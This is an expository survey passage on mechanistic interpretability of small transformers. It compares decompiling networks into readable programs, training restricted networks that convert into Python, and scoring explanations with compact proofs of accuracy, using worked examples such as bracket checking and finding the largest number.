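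| String so far | Beginning-of-sequence token | Opening brackets | Closing brackets | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | Either bracket |
| ( ) | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | An opening bracket or the end |
| ( ( ( ( | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | A closing bracket |

The string may end when opening and closing brackets make up equal shares of the tokens so far. Checking the depth limit of four also requires the beginning-of-sequence token, which occurs once, so its share is that of a single symbol. After four opening brackets, the difference between the bracket shares is 4/5, exactly four times the beginning-of-sequence token's share of 1/5, so a fifth opening bracket would exceed the limit.

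A person would probably track the depth by adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. The recovered program instead compares the totals of the two brackets using uniform attention, which Wen and colleagues had proved could work. Networks trained for maximum depths of 2 and 12 gave the two brackets different weights in the average, and their programs were somewhat more complicated.

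The sorting program attends to the smallest number that is larger than the current one. Urdshals and Urdshals had inferred the same method by reading the weights of a different network. Agreement between two groups using different techniques is better evidence than either result alone, although both studied small networks that write the sorted list one number at a time.

### The network's algorithm, or a program that matches it?

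Huang and colleagues started with an exact rewriting of the network and deleted parts, so each remaining line of the recovered program corresponds to something in the network. This is the best reason to think that the program is the network's algorithm. The decompiler for Tracr weights, by contrast, can succeed by producing any code that gives the right outputs.

But besides deleting parts, the later steps also train the constants that replace them, refit the split MLPs, and adjust the remaining matrices using the loss on the original task. The final program could therefore compute some things differently from the network. Match accuracy can't detect this because it compares only predictions. It also allows the program to disagree with the network on up to 10% of inputs.

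Much of a recovered program can also remain unexplained. Library functions and rules replaced only 34% of the attention comparisons, 30% of the logit matrices and 19% of the MLP operations. The second line of the bracket program is still a learned function. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with 11 sample inputs, so the rule about shares is their interpretation of the function, not part of the program.

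Repeated pruning runs are more relevant to whether one network has several valid descriptions. Huang and colleagues compared all the runs with over 90% match accuracy for each of 21 networks. For 17 networks, every run kept a set of connections that either contained the published set or lay inside it. Every run gave the same program for 10 networks, while the other 11 each had more than one acceptable program. The agreement is reassuring, but all the runs used the same library and the same kind of pruning, so they might share the same mistakes.

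Training networks with different seeds tests whether the recovered program varies across networks. On the task of finding the most frequent character, all ten networks gave the same program, although pruning had left seven different sets of connections. The program doesn't record which head or layer performs the computation, so it can be the same when the circuits differ. But on the task of copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, the seven networks that could be decompiled gave four different programs.

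An interchange intervention would test the steps more directly. Suppose the bracket network has read "( )", and we replace its attention output at the last position with the one it computes after reading only "(". According to the program, the network should now allow either bracket and forbid the end. If it still allows the end, some of its information about depth reaches the output by a route that the program leaves out.

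### Networks that convert into code

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) avoid approximate extraction by restricting the network before they train it. Each part writes its result to a separate place in the residual stream, as in a Tracr network. An ordinary attention head reads named variables, matches each value of one variable with a single value of another, and copies information from one position. Special heads count matches. Each MLP is a lookup table with two inputs.

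Choices between separate options are hard to learn by gradient descent, so training starts with mixtures of the options. A head may at first read a mixture of several variables, with one gradually coming to dominate. After training, the researchers keep only the most likely option for each choice and convert the network into Python. The code computes exactly what this final network does, so the mechanism is known even though nobody chose it.

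Friedman and colleagues reported the share of output tokens that were correct. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained new networks of this kind and also counted how often the whole answer was correct. They report figures for the best network on each task, not averages.

| Task | Tokens correct, Friedman and colleagues | Tokens correct, Lee and colleagues | Whole answers correct, Lee and colleagues |
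|---|---|---|---|
| Count each token's occurrences | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sort | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse | 99.8% | 99.96% | 99.8% |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.3% | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.1% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Count tokens that are equally frequent | 98.4% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| List tokens by frequency | 75.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Add two numbers | Not tested | 75.1% | 2.7% |

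The restrictions usually reduce accuracy. Friedman and colleagues found that standard transformers did better on most of the algorithmic tasks, and the gap exceeded 50% in the hardest setting, with longer inputs and more possible tokens. The drop in accuracy was smaller on language tasks, and the restricted network did better than a standard transformer at finding names of people, places and organisations in news reports. Its F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) was 76.1, compared with 70.5 for the standard transformer.

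Sharpening the choices causes part of the loss. In one of Lee and colleagues' addition runs, a network that still used mixtures got 90.5% of whole answers right, while the code extracted at the same point in training got the digits right in only 14.2% of cases. The code is therefore exact for the final network but may poorly describe the more accurate network it came from.

### How learned code differs from human code

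A person can write RASP programs for sorting and reversing that need two layers with one head each, while the best learned networks had three layers with eight heads each. Friedman and colleagues examined a smaller sorting network, with about 300 lines of code, and found that it used a variety of heuristics. For example, one head attends to a 1 when filling the first places in the sorted list and to a 4 when filling later ones. If that number is in the list, the head raises its score for the place being filled. This makes sense for short lists of small numbers, but it isn't a general way to sort.

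Training failed to find the human solution even when the restricted network could represent it. To reverse a string, a person can find its length, subtract each position from that length, and copy the token at the resulting position. On strings of up to 16 tokens, networks that started from random weights got only 23% to 24% of tokens right. When the researchers set the attention choices and the MLP's inputs by hand, training found the remaining parts, and three runs reached 99.9%, 99.9% and 80.8%. When just one of the second attention layer's choices was left random, accuracy fell to between 14% and 40%.

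These networks would make useful tests for other interpretability methods. Their code is known, as in a Tracr network, but the algorithm is learned in training rather than written by a programmer. The algorithm may still differ from what an unrestricted network would learn, because the restrictions affect which algorithms training can find.

Having the code isn't the same as understanding the algorithm. Lee and colleagues studied two programs that list tokens by frequency, each with over 2,000 lines of Python and 96 learned heads and MLPs. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, one program should have returned 4, 3, 1 but returned 4, 4, 1. They traced the second place in the answer:

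| | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except one count of the 4s | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| That count | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The program correctly counted four 4s, but the count lowered the score for 3 much more than the score for 4. This fully explains why one answer beat the other on this input. It doesn't explain how the program ranks tokens in general, and Lee and colleagues did not recover the full algorithm. As Davies and Khakzar point out about the forward pass, a complete record of the steps may be too detailed to count as an explanation.

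Readable code makes it easier to find the cause of a mistake. One counting program got every answer in its test set right, but when given seven 4s it answered 6. Its attention head had counted correctly, but the program had no way to output 7 because no training example had that answer. The explanation "it counts matching tokens" describes the steps correctly, but someone relying on it alone would have expected the program to answer 7.

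Lee and colleagues retrained five networks with added examples of larger counts, then checked them on all 335,922 inputs of up to seven values drawn from six symbols. The networks made no mistakes. The time needed for such checks grows quickly with input length. For the task of counting equally frequent tokens, an automated solver took about 100 minutes to check inputs of total length seven and had not finished length eight after eight hours.

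### Scoring an explanation by a proof

If we understand how a network works, we shouldn't have to try every input to know how accurate it is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) test an explanation by using it to write a program that computes a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights. A good explanation should allow a proof that is short (quick to compute) and tight (close to the true accuracy). The bound must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation leads to a longer proof or a lower bound.

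Gross and colleagues used small transformers that find the largest of K numbers. An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose a network reads four numbers from 0 to 63. Its single attention head gives each number four times the weight of the next lower number, except that 63 gets only 2.5 times the weight of 62. The logit for each answer is the total attention on that number. Given 63, 62, 62, 62, the network wrongly answers 62 because the three 62s outweigh the 63. It makes this mistake only on the four orderings of this list.

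| What the proof checks | Cases | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every list | 16,777,216 | 99.99998% |
| Each pair of largest and next-largest numbers | 2,080 | 99.7% |
| Each largest number | 64 | 93.9% |

The shortest proof assumes the worst case, in which the other three numbers are each one less than the largest. This works for every largest number except 63, so the proof counts all 1,024,255 lists containing a 63 as possible mistakes. The middle proof also uses the next-largest number, so it counts only the 47,630 lists that contain both 63 and 62. Both proofs depend on the explanation that attention rises with the size of the number. If that were false, the checks on the weights would fail and the proofs would guarantee a lower accuracy.

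Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network makes proofs shorter, and that tighter guarantees correlate with more faithful explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for scoring any explanation of a network's causal mechanism and presents the same result as established. That seems too strong, because the experiments covered a single task and used one-layer networks without MLPs. Gross and colleagues also made little progress in shortening the part of the proof about the head's output after it attends to a number.

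The main obstacle to such proofs was what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, the small differences, with no apparent pattern, between a trained network's weights and any tidy explanation of them. Suppose the network scores the correct answer 2 points above the next best, and three parts of the network each have an error that could change this lead by up to 1 point. The errors would rarely all push in the same direction, but a proof has to allow for a total change of 3, so it can't guarantee that the network answers correctly. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

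Wu and colleagues later applied the method to networks with an MLP when they compared explanations of how networks combine permutations.

### Ranking two explanations that both pass

In the network where A and B each copy an input bit X, and the output is 1 if either is 1, an explanation can name A, B or both. Each method treats these three explanations differently:

| | Through A alone | Through B alone | Through both |
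|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning, with the other unit fixed at 0 | Matches every answer | Matches every answer | Matches every answer, but is longer |
| Proof of accuracy | Guarantees 50% | Guarantees 50% | Guarantees 100% |
| Readable code | Leaves out a line | Leaves out a line | Complete |

Pruning selects the wrong explanation here. Both short programs match perfectly, so a search for the shortest one would arbitrarily delete A or B. Huang and colleagues rank programs by length and match accuracy, which is a reasonable way to find one a person can read, but it doesn't show that a longer program is less true to the network.

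A proof has to account for B, because B might change the answer. If X is 1, then A is 1 and the output must be right. If X is 0, an explanation that mentions only A doesn't rule out B being 1, so it guarantees the right output for only one of the two inputs. Requiring a proof therefore penalises explanations that leave out parts that matter, which pruning doesn't do. The routes through A and B still tie, as they should, because neither is better.

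Even complete explanations can still tie. The two XOR formulas that differ only in whether they store a value or its negation would need the same checks, so their proofs would have the same length and give the same guarantee. Rewriting the network as a D-RASP program works better when explanations group the steps differently. If a transformer added p, q and r in a single attention step, its program would have no variable for p + q or q + r, so it would match neither of the two-step explanations that passed the interchange test.

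When code is readable, researchers can check claims about individual steps by running it, so they don't have to rank those claims. They still need another way to choose between summaries of 2,000 lines of code.

Proofs give the most informative ranking of the three, but ranking them by length can give a different result from ranking them by tightness. In the largest-number example, the proof with 64 cases is shorter but less tight than the one with 2,080, though both rely on a correct account of the same network. Someone who wants to know why the network occasionally answers 62 needs the longer proof. Wu and colleagues also acknowledged that a weak guarantee is not enough to reject an explanation.
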